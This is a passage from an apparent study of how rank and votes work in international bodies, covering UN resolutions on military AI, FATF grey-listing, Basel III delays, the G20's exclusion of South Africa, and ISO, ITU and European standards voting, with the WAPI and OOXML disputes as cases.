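| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five and Argentina, the Central African Republic, France, United Kingdom |

Unlike the outcome of a consensus meeting, a recorded vote shows which governments were opposed. Russia and the United States voted the same way on all three resolutions, so the account of Russia as a lone opponent is a better description of tactics in Geneva than of what governments want.

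The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, which states are not obliged to follow. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted against the one on nuclear weapons, which "demanded" that humans keep control of the command systems. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they presumably objected less to the principle than to the Assembly prescribing it.

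The resolution on military AI only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The one on autonomous weapons asked the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", which returned the matter to the forum where one state could block it. In October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The result in Geneva a month later shows that a majority in New York has little effect in a forum that decides by consensus.

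Supporters of a treaty have ways around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts at 65, can have the UN Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. The coalition also reports that more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the review conference, so supporters seem to have enough votes. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote.

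These routes cannot secure the consent of the states that make most of the weapons. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions went outside the CCW and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In March 2025 Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions because it feared Russia and did not want to give up a weapon that Russia kept.

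## Small financial clubs whose rules reach outsiders

Governments that wrote their own treaties on landmines and cluster munitions could not bind the states that stayed out. Three small groups of financial officials come much closer to binding outsiders, although none is based on a treaty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation among large economies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Members of each body are roughly equal, so the important difference in rank is between members and outsiders.

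### Who gets in

| Body | Members | Main ground for admission |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Importance of the country's banks to international stability |
| FSB | Authorities from 24 countries and territories and the EU, plus international bodies | Responsibility for financial stability |
| FATF | 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations | "Strategic importance" |

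According to U4, a research service on corruption, strategic importance can mean a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. In all three bodies, the existing members judge the candidates. South Africa is the only African country in any of them.

All three decide by consensus, and their texts have no legal force. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members promise to apply its standards at home by an agreed date and to let the other members check that they have. The FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) contains similar promises but sets no dates.

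The FSB has its own formal ranking of members. Article 11 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives each jurisdiction a number of plenary seats that reflects the size of its economy, its financial market activity and its arrangements for financial stability. The membership list, last amended in 2018, has three authorities each for the G-7 countries, Brazil, China and India; two each for twelve other countries and the EU; and one each for Hong Kong and Singapore.

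FSB seats are distributed much more evenly than IMF votes. The United States has about 25 times as many IMF votes as Argentina, but only three authorities on the FSB's list, compared with two for Argentina. A third seat adds no vote, because the plenary works by consensus, but it lets a country send its securities regulator along with its finance ministry and central bank, giving it expertise on more subjects.

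### How a voluntary standard reaches a non-member

The FATF has the most developed method:

1. A government outside the FATF joins one of nine regional bodies modelled on it and promises to apply its standards. Members and non-members together made up 205 committed jurisdictions by 2019, according to Regulation Asia's *Task Force to Adopt 'Open-Ended' Mandate Starting in 2020* (2019).
2. Assessors from other countries examine its laws and how well they work, and publish the result.
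3. If the result is poor enough, the country gets an observation period, usually a year, in which to improve. If it fails to, the FATF's plenary can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of reforms to complete. A separate "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.
4. National regulators pass the lists on to banks. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their procedures, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.
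5. Banks reassess their customers in the listed country and the accounts they hold for its banks. Some demand more documents, raise charges or close accounts, and investors may look elsewhere.
6. The government changes its laws, assessors visit, and the plenary removes it from the list.

Only the plenary can list or delist a country, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains to its readers. Uganda is not a member.

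No one orders the listed government to do anything. An American bank's duties come from American law, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* notes that a grey listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer from the listed country. But the FATF does intend to put pressure on governments, and says in *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* that its warnings push them to fix their weaknesses "in order to maintain their position in the global economy".

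The EU goes further than the United States. The European Commission puts most grey-listed countries on its own list of high-risk countries outside the EU, and the law then requires banks to make extra checks. Bulgaria was on the FATF's grey list until October 2026 but could not appear on the Commission's list because it is an EU member.

GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering* argues that member states have politicised the FATF's lists. In February 2018 the United States and several European governments proposed to grey-list Pakistan, which is not an FATF member. China, the Gulf Cooperation Council and Turkey objected. Reuters reported that China and the Council then gave way, and quoted a Pakistani official as saying that under the FATF's rules one country's opposition was not enough to block a decision. If he was right, the FATF's consensus rule is looser than the WTO's, under which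 Turkey could have blocked the decision alone.

Basel standards spread with less open pressure. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* describes them as widely implemented in countries outside the committee. One reason is that the IMF and the World Bank use the committee's core principles to assess banking supervision, even in countries with no seat on the committee.

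### What a listing costs

The American political scientist Julia Morse tested whether listing by the FATF changes national law. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) follows countries after the FATF introduced its present lists in 2010 and compares how soon each criminalized terrorist financing as the FATF recommends. Listed countries did so sooner than comparable unlisted ones. Morse attributes this to banks and investors, who treat a listing as credible information about risk and may restrict credit until the government complies.

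Passing a law is the easiest part of the FATF's standards to observe and probably the easiest to meet. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, the FATF's president said in October 2026 that assessors had rated effectiveness as low for 84 percent of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries. Many governments evidently have the laws but lack the investigators and courts to enforce them.

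*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, such as growth, debt and political stability. Kida and Paetzold therefore used machine learning to select, from a large set of such factors, the ones that best predicted listing or capital flows, and controlled for them.

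The estimate is very large, and the method can adjust only for measured differences. If investors were already leaving because of a scandal that does not appear in the data, the estimate would wrongly count their departure as an effect of the list. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in 2016 using records of payments between banks. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Payments received would be expected to fall if foreign banks became more cautious, so the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size.

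### When a member is late

The Basel Committee and the FATF also review their own members, so a powerful member that breaks its promises should in principle face the same process.

The Basel rules require a bank to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of its assets. The minimum is 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, so a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50 percent needs capital of 100 × 0.50 × 0.08 = 4. If the bank's own model puts the weight at 25 percent, it needs only 2. The final part of Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis, limits how far banks can lower their requirements with their own models. The committee completed it in December 2017. Members were supposed to start applying it in January 2022, but they later moved the date to January 2023.

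American regulators first proposed rules to implement Basel III's final standards in July 2023 and dropped them after strong opposition from banks. They made a second proposal on 19 March 2026 (Mondaq, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) notes that it set no deadline. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026). By then the United States was almost four years late.

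Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that critics attacked the 2023 version for demanding more capital than the Basel standard does. Their campaign was therefore not simply for weaker rules. The 2026 version would reduce the capital required of the largest banks by up to an estimated 4.8 percent.

Nobody penalised the United States for the delay, and other members delayed too. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks, and Britain put off its version until January 2027. Both cited uncertainty about what the Americans would do, as Drezner's theory of market size would predict. The EU had little to fear from the committee. After assessors rated its earlier capital rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014, it kept most of the disputed provisions. NCAER's *Basel Committee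 at 50* reports that some members had resisted these peer assessments and complained that they were too mechanical.

The FATF can grey-list its own members. Turkey was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa from 2023 to October 2025. No G-7 country has ever been on it. The FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but its other results kept it well clear of the list. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. The FATF adopted its next evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and is due to publish it in December.

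Even if the plenary listed the United States, the last steps of the process would probably fail. A bank in New York can do without the business of a bank in Kampala, but the Kampala bank needs its New York account to make payments in dollars and could hardly close it because of an FATF warning.

### A club without a charter

The G20 has no charter, permanent secretariat or written rule on admission. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it hosts the summit and sends the invitations.

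In November 2025, after the United States had boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the next one, in Miami. His reasons, according to TRT World's *Trump bars South Africa from 2026 G20 summit in Miami* (2025), were the alleged killing of white farmers (an accusation South Africa rejects) and South Africa's refusal to hand over the presidency in the customary ceremony. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported in October that the list for the summit on 14 and 15 December 2026 omitted South Africa and included Poland, which is not a member. The list also had thirteen guest countries, none of them African, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026).

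South Africa insisted it was still a full member but did not fight the exclusion. Its president said he would not try to organise a boycott, and his spokesman hoped other members would "register their displeasure" (Modern Ghana, *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban*, 2025). In January 2026 it withdrew from G20 activities for the year.

Some members objected to South Africa's exclusion. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the African Union's commission, condemned it in April, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called in October for South Africa to attend. Костина (2026) claims in *Прошли демаршем*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, that most members opposed the exclusion. That is plausible, though a Russian newspaper has some interest in reporting splits between Washington and its allies. The objections did the host little harm. The African Union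 went on taking part and endorsed the whole of the finance ministers' statement, while China withheld its support from four paragraphs. According to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026), South Africa's ambassador in Washington was saying by late October that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host.

The host's control of invitations is not formal authority as defined here, because no written rule grants it. Custom clearly allows a host to add guests, but it is doubtful whether a host may leave out a member, and two earlier hosts did not. In 2014 Australia's foreign minister suggested that Vladimir Putin might be kept away from the Brisbane summit. The other BRICS countries replied that no single member could determine the G20's character, and Putin attended. In 2022 President Biden wanted Russia out of the group, but Indonesia,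 the host, kept Russia's invitation open and invited Ukraine as a guest.

So two middle-sized hosts did not exclude a great power, but a great power, as host, excluded a middle-sized member. Because both the host and the target differed, these cases cannot show which mattered more. But it is hard to imagine South Africa barring the United States in 2025 and the other members carrying on as usual.

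The other clubs have rules against this. All FSB members are entitled to attend its plenary, and its chair must consult them before inviting outsiders. A country can host an FATF meeting only if it is able to let every member attend. The host government can still refuse visas, but members could then cite the rule as grounds for moving the meeting. Without a written rule, custom can change in a single year. The heads of the UN, the IMF and the World Bank usually attend G20 summits, but the United States left them out too, according to 凤凰网's *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”* (2026). Any group that admits by invitation could have the same weakness, including the closed network of government institutes that test AI models.

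### The case for small clubs, and the people outside them

Small clubs can act quickly. The Basel Committee agreed the core of Basel III in September 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, whereas the WTO's much larger membership never concluded the Doha round. The committee's delegates are specialist bank supervisors. Their countries also share the risk, since a failure in one large financial centre quickly spreads to the others. Scott (2023) makes a related case for coordination after 2008 in *A Medium Term 5-10 Year Vision for the Financial Stability Board*. Financial institutions depended on one another across borders, and if each country had written its own rules, firms could have moved business to wherever the rules were weakest.

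This is a good argument for having the main financial centres write common rules, but a weaker one for leaving out poor countries to which the rules will apply. The FATF reasons that global safeguards are only as strong as the weakest country's, so it needs the cooperation of the very governments that have no seat. More than a third of the least developed countries have been on the grey list, according to IFC Review's *A united front boosting economic growth through strong global defences*. Regional bodies can put these countries' views to the plenary, but *The participation of low and middle-income countries* (Maslen, 2023) reports a body of research that finds this insufficient.

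The 2008 crisis widened the clubs, because it had started in the United States and Europe and the rich countries needed China, India and Brazil to help contain it. In 2009 the Basel Committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, and the G20's leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, which the G-7 had created in 1999, into the larger FSB. The FSB set up six regional groups to consult non-members. It also has a smaller steering committee that prepares the plenary's decisions, the kind of inner tier that Viola expects when membership widens. In 2014 it gave five existing members, Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, a second plenary seat each (FSB 2014).

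The FATF made a different kind of concession by changing which countries it lists. It now gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It reviews a least developed country only if FATF members agree that the country poses a significant risk, and it may then give the country two years to improve before listing it. The FATF expects this change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next round of assessments. Its members can reverse the change by consensus, without the agreement of the countries that the change protects.

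## One member, one vote: how ISO, IEC and the ITU decide

The main international standards bodies are much more open than the FATF, where most of the countries it lists have no vote on the standards that put them there. ISO and the IEC admit one national standards organisation per country, the ITU admits states, and each full member has one vote. No member of ISO or the IEC has a veto. Ballots on Wi-Fi security and document formats show what a large state and a large company could and could not achieve under these rules.

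### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC now follow a single set of procedures for their technical work, the directives of ISO/IEC (2026). A national body chooses how far to take part in each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, while an observer (O-member) receives the documents and may comment and attend. A body may also stay out, and it can change its status at any time, which became important in 2007.

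A standard normally goes through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** The committee's P-members have 12 weeks to vote on whether to start the project. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least five of the supporters must each nominate an expert (four in a committee with 16 P-members or fewer).
2. **Drafting.** A working group of experts writes the text. Experts whom P-members appoint act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates.
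3. **Committee draft.** Members of the committee comment for at least eight weeks, and the chair decides whether there is consensus.
4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote on the draft within 12 weeks.
5. **Approval.** If the comments lead to technical changes, all national bodies usually vote again on a final draft, within six weeks. Otherwise the text skips this stage.
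6. **Publication.**

"Consensus" has a weaker meaning here than at the WTO or in the talks on autonomous weapons. Under the ISO/IEC directives it means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders must hear such opposition and try to resolve it, but it is "not akin to a right to veto". If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, and the objector can appeal. Russia could not have held up such a committee for a week over the admission of observers.

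The leaders also decide, case by case, which interests are important. A complaint from a country with a large industry in the field is more likely to be judged important than one from a country that imports the product. Under Stone's theory, one would look for informal influence in this kind of discretion.

### Two tests for a draft

At the enquiry and approval stages a draft has to pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions do not count. Suppose a committee has 30 P-members and that 15 other national bodies also vote:

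| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| P-members | 21 | 9 |
| Other national bodies | 12 | 3 |
| All | 33 | 12 |

The draft passes the two-thirds test, because 21 of 30 is 70 percent, but fails the one-quarter test, because 12 of 45 is 26.7 percent. It is therefore rejected, although 33 of the 45 bodies voted for it. If one of the twelve opponents abstained, 11 of 44 votes would be against, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass.

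With these numbers, it takes 11 P-members or 12 national bodies of any kind to stop a draft, so neither the United States nor China can do it alone. P-members' votes count in both tests and other members' votes in only one. This gives more say to those who do the work, but any national body can become a P-member. The rule resembles the double majority that could protect borrowers at the IMF, except that neither count depends on money.

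Some rules are still harder on small members. A vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments, and a national body with no engineers in the field may have trouble writing them. The one-vote rule helps continents with many countries. The EU has no vote of its own, but its 27 member states have 27 national bodies, while the United States and India have one each. American companies often complain about this, though the Europeans do not always vote together.

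### A great power loses: WAPI

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to include a Chinese security system called WAPI (Wireless Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to Ellinger (2006). The US government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement and took WAPI to ISO.

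An international standard would have made the requirement easier to revive, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours regulations based on international standards. Ellinger thought China might rely on this.

WAPI competed with 802.11i, a security standard from the US-based Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The dispute reached the ISO/IEC subcommittee on networks in November 2004. WAPI began on a fast track, which skips the early drafting stages. Fleishman (2005) reported in *WAPI Whacked* that a procedural move then shifted WAPI to a slower track while 802.11i stayed on the fast one, and that the Chinese delegation walked out. After months of talks that included the leaders of ISO and the IEC, both proposals went to parallel fast-track ballots.

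National bodies had until early March 2006 to vote. InformationWeek gave these percentages from documents that EE Times had obtained, and CERNET, China's academic computer network, reported the number of votes in favour:

| Proposal | Support | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| WAPI | 22% | 8 |
| 802.11i | 86% | 24 |

A ballot-resolution meeting confirmed 802.11i in June, and it came out as a standard in July.

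Some national bodies explained in their comments that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed way. The IEEE standard came from an open process, and manufacturers were already using it. The Chinese industry group behind WAPI called the result "unjust" and blamed the IEEE's "unethical behavior", in a statement quoted in *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. The group later asked ISO to investigate and claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*.

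Whatever the IEEE's conduct, the voting rule treated China the same as any other member. China had one vote for its own proposal and could not block the competing one. The rule did not favor the United States either. Its advantages were products already on the market, engineers who could answer technical questions, and a government that had helped to stop the Chinese requirement before any committee voted.

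Defeat at ISO hurt China less than it would have hurt Paraguay. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported within days that China would go on using WAPI at home. In 2009 the China National Body told the other members that it would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of what it called security loopholes. By 2010 Apple and other foreign companies were selling phones in China that supported WAPI. A country with a small market could not have persuaded them to support its own standard. Drezner's argument about market size explains this better than ISO's rules do, but China's market did not win it votes abroad.

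### A company wins at the second attempt: OOXML

Microsoft has no vote at ISO, but in 2007 it badly wanted its Office Open XML (OOXML) document format to become an international standard. Several governments had begun to ask for documents in standardised formats, and a competing format, OpenDocument, had become an ISO standard in 2006. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry association, submitted OOXML to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, which now also has a subcommittee on AI. Ecma used a fast track that starts at the enquiry vote, so national bodies first saw the text as a finished draft.

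They voted twice. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* quotes ISO's announcement of the first result, and ISO (2008) announced the second:

| Ballot closed | P-members' votes in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 53% | 26% | Failed both tests |
| March 2008 | 75% | 14% | Passed both tests |

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the September result as a success, because 51 members, or 74 percent of those voting yes or no, had supported the format. The figure was accurate, which means 18 of the 69 votes were against. If one of those opponents had abstained, the format would have passed the one-quarter test. It was further from passing the other test, because P-members had split 17 to 15, with nine abstentions, and five opponents would have had to change sides.

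The fast-track rules provided for a meeting on the comments, after which members had 30 days to change their votes. The organisers reduced the 3,500 comments to just over 1,000 separate issues. In five days in Geneva, delegates discussed the issues that national members considered most important and settled the others by vote. ISO attributes the second result to the revisions, which it says satisfied enough of the objectors. The revisions probably did satisfy some of them, though delegates cannot have examined 1,000 issues closely in a week.

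Critics were more concerned with who had been voting. Each national body decides its vote in its own way, often through a committee that companies can join for a fee. In Sweden, 23 new members joined the committee, some of them the day before it voted yes on OOXML. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that a Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies about the vote, which Microsoft called one person's mistake. The Swedish body annulled the decision and abstained.

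Microsoft's *Open XML* defended the members that joined late. It argued that they had done so of their own accord, that both Microsoft and IBM had been contacting companies, and that Google had also joined late, to vote no. All this was within the rules. That defence is fair, but it also means that the rules let either side change a country's vote by bringing in enough companies at the last moment. *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007), from the European digital rights group EDRi, also lists accusations of Microsoft influence in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, the Netherlands and the United States.

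Eleven national bodies also became P-members of SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats, shortly before the September ballot. BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) found that in three later ballots on other subjects, Poland was the only newcomer to vote yes or no. Colombia abstained twice, and the rest did not vote. Ballots needed a 50 percent turnout, and according to *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, low turnout was bringing the subcommittee's other work to a halt.

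These eleven upgrades in SC 34 are weaker evidence of vote-stacking than they look, because the two-thirds test counted only the votes of P-members of JTC 1. Critics also pointed to late upgrades in JTC 1, which did affect that test. A yes vote from a P-member helps a draft pass both the two-thirds and one-quarter tests, while a yes from any other national body helps only with the one-quarter test. Even so, there were too few new P-members to get the format approved in 2007.

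The current directives discourage this behaviour a little. A P-member that misses a required vote gets a reminder, and if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer. It can become a P-member again after 12 months. The directives still allow a national body to upgrade just before a ballot.

The votes on OOXML did not follow the pattern that Lake's theory of hierarchy would predict. The US national body supported OOXML in both rounds, but those of Britain, France, Canada and New Zealand voted against it in 2007. Close allies evidently felt free to disagree with the US about file formats, though the American government may not have cared enough to ask for their support. Large countries also lost in 2008, when the national bodies of China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Canada were among the ten that still voted no. The national bodies of Brazil, India,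 South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but the boards that oversee technical work at ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals.

This resembles the market for the votes of temporary members of the UN Security Council. Because every vote has the same weight, a company gains as much from persuading a national committee of ten members as one of a hundred, and the smaller committee is usually easier to persuade. Equal votes protect small countries from being outweighed, but they also give companies a reason to try to capture those countries' standards committees.

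### The ITU: states vote and companies write

Besides its 194 member states, the ITU has more than 1,000 other members, mostly companies, universities and research institutes. These members pay fees and take part in technical work but cannot vote at the ITU's governing conferences. Malcolm Johnson, then the ITU's deputy head, told Reuters in 2022 that states made the high-level decisions while private members did most of the standards work (iTnews, *International Telecommunications Union gets new head*).

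The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Its standards sector has two ways of approving them:

- The alternative approval process covers most technical texts. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, states and companies have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a point of substance, the draft becomes a Recommendation. If a dispute lasts until a study group meeting, one state's opposition is not enough to stop the text there, but two states can.
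- The traditional approval process covers texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on telephone numbering and charges. The ITU first consults all member states, and at least 70 percent of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide. At the meeting, a single state can then block the text.

Under the alternative process, a company can delay a text by commenting, but only states can block one. A government that dislikes a draft on facial recognition, for example, has a good reason to argue that the draft has policy implications, because the procedure for such texts would turn its objection into a veto. Every state present has this veto, as at the WTO.

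### The elections in Doha

ITU members elect their senior officials by secret ballot every four years. On 12 November 2026, in Doha, they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week (2026). In 2022 she won 139 of 172 votes against a Russian candidate, Rashid Ismailov, who got 25. President Biden and his secretary of state had publicly supported her.

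The larger majority is poor evidence that American influence has grown. ITU's *Elections*, a pre-vote list of candidates, includes no other candidate for the post in 2026, and many governments will vote for a competent incumbent whatever they think of her country. The job also carries less power than the campaigns suggest. Some observers described the 2022 contest as a battle for control of the internet, but Johnson replied that the secretary-general "doesn't determine policy".

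The other posts drew more competition. Adel Darwish of Bahrain became deputy secretary-general, a post for which Brazil and the Bahamas had also put up candidates. Eric Fournier of France won the radio bureau, where Germany also had a candidate. Nele Leosk of Estonia won the development bureau, whose director, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, had also been a candidate. Seizo Onoe of Japan kept the standards bureau. Small countries can evidently win senior posts against larger ones under this rule.

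The ITU's Council governs it between these conferences and oversees its strategy and budget. The Council's 48 seats are divided among five regions, and no state holds one permanently. Business News This Week (2026) lists the members elected for 2027 to 2030, who include every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

Russia stood for election, and the Straits Times' *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation by getting posts* reported beforehand that it wanted a Council seat and a place on the Radio Regulations Board. The board hears disputes about radio frequencies, including complaints that Russia interferes with satellite signals. Russia won neither post, and its region's places on the board went to candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan.

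Russia lost support at the ITU after it invaded Ukraine. In 2018 it won its Council seat with 136 votes, one fewer than Romania, which led the region. In 2022 it received 73 and lost, for the first time according to officials quoted in HotNews.ro's *Bogdan Aurescu, ministrul Afacerilor Externe*. In 2026 eight countries stood for the region's five seats. Azerbaijan came first with 129 votes, according to Report's *Azerbaijan re-elected to International Telecommunication Union council* (2026), down from 154 in 2022. Romania won its seat with 110, according to Prompt Media's *România a câștigat cel de-al 9-lea mandat în Consiliul ITU* (2026), down from 160 in 2022.

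These lower totals mean the winners had a closer contest than four years earlier. Diplomats had told Reuters that some governments wanted to restore normal relations with Russia, which may have gained it votes, but those votes could instead have gone to Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, which were also candidates.

Russia has still won some posts. In November 2025 its nominees for vice-chair positions in the ITU's development sector were elected after other states insisted on a formal vote, according to the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Candidates whom a region has agreed on usually go through without a vote. Russia keeps its full rights in the study groups even when members deny it a post, so it can still block a text under the traditional process, as any member can.

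### Where states have no vote

Governments have no vote as governments in some of the most important technical bodies. Each of these bodies also treats its participants as equals in some sense, but the participants are people or companies:

| Body | What it standardises | Who decides | What a text needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Internet protocols | Individuals, with no formal membership | "Rough consensus", as the chairs judge it |
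| IEEE | Wi-Fi and many other technologies | Individual engineers or, in some groups, companies | Usually 75% of the votes in the final ballot |
| 3GPP | Mobile networks | Companies and other organisations, through regional standards bodies | Consensus, or 71% of the votes cast |

At the IETF, a working group may gauge support for an idea by how loudly people hum for or against it. The chairs then decide whether the group has dealt with the objections, regardless of how many people raised them. In the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, engineers earn a vote by attending meetings. A trade ministry official could earn one the same way, but it would be one vote among hundreds.

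A company that can send forty engineers to such meetings has an advantage over one that can send two, and a country with no such companies may have no say. Sovereign equality does not protect such a country, because the members of these bodies are not states. This helps explain why governments that want more state control of the internet tend to favour the ITU, and why the United States, with its many large technology companies, has usually preferred private bodies.

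The two kinds of body also affect each other. In the WAPI dispute, states' representatives at ISO chose a text that engineers had written at the IEEE, where China as a state had no vote. By the time of the 2006 ballot, the technical decisions that mattered most to it had already been made elsewhere.

### Europe puts rank into the rules

The European bodies have written inequality into their voting rules. CEN, which covers most products, and CENELEC, which covers electrical ones, have national standards organisations from 34 countries as members. They decide many things by consensus, but when they vote on a European standard the draft has to pass two tests:

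- at least 55 percent of the members voting are in favour
- the countries in favour have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting

Members that abstain are not counted in either test. If all 34 vote, Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom together have about 38 percent of the population, enough to defeat a draft that the other 31 countries support. Malta, Iceland and Luxembourg together have about 0.3 percent, so their opposition would make almost no difference to the population test. An earlier version of the rule gave each country a fixed number of votes, again with more for large countries.

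National bodies that have weighted votes in CEN and CENELEC accept equal votes at ISO. A member of CEN or CENELEC must adopt every European standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, even if it voted no, while a member of ISO can ignore the result. This explains the difference better than strength does, since Germany is equally large in all three organisations. Large countries accept being outvoted on a text they may ignore, but insist on more votes when the result binds them. Kaya explains the IMF's weighted votes in a similar way.

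The third European body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has companies as direct members, many of them subsidiaries of American and Asian groups. A company's number of votes depends on its fee, which rises with its turnover in the field. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the national bodies that represent all the interests in a country.

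The Commission had a particular reason to worry about a foreign company with many votes, because that company could help decide what European law requires in practice. The Commission can ask CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard in support of an EU law. Once it has published a reference to that standard, a product that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

Regulation 2022/2480, which the EU adopted in December 2022 and which has applied since July 2023, removes those votes at three points. When the Commission requests a standard, only national standards bodies may decide:

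1. whether to accept or refuse the request
2. whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it
3. whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard or other specification.

The regulation changed little at CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes. At ETSI, national bodies already decided on formal European Standards, so the regulation mainly affected decisions on accepting requests and on other kinds of specification.

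Industry groups objected that the companies understand the technology, while many national bodies have few telecommunications experts. They also warned that other governments might copy the rule and shut out European companies. The first objection is serious, but the regulation still lets engineers from companies such as Huawei and Qualcomm propose wording and argue for it in ETSI working groups. Their employers cannot vote on whether the finished text becomes the standard that the Commission requested.

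## Secretariats, chairs and experts: who does the work in standards bodies

By the time national bodies vote on a draft standard at the enquiry stage, a working group has often spent a year or more on the text, and a national body that took no part can only approve it, reject it or ask for changes. ISO/IEC procedures state that national bodies should make their position clear early, and describe substantial comments at meetings as "counter-productive" because other delegations cannot consult at home before they answer. A country's influence therefore depends heavily on whether it had people in the working group that wrote the first draft.

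### What office-holders can do to a text

A committee's secretariat is a national body, such as Germany's DIN, which assigns an employee to manage the committee and pays for the work. Individuals hold the other offices.

| Office | Who chooses the holder | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | The technical management board for a main committee, usually the parent committee for a subcommittee | Circulates drafts, prepares agendas, collects comments, proposes deadlines |
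| Chair | The secretariat nominates, and the management board appoints the chairs of main committees | Runs meetings and judges whether there is consensus on a draft |
| Convenor | The committee | Leads the experts in a working group and sums up what they have agreed |
| Project editor | The committee or its working group | Keeps the text and proposes answers to comments |

Suppose the first draft of a helmet standard says that manufacturers "shall" test every batch. In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A country whose manufacturers test once a year submits a comment through its national body asking for "should". The editor can propose accepting the comment, accepting it with different wording, or rejecting it. If the experts are divided and nobody insists, the original word will probably stay, so the country that supplied the first draft doesn't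 need a majority to keep "shall".

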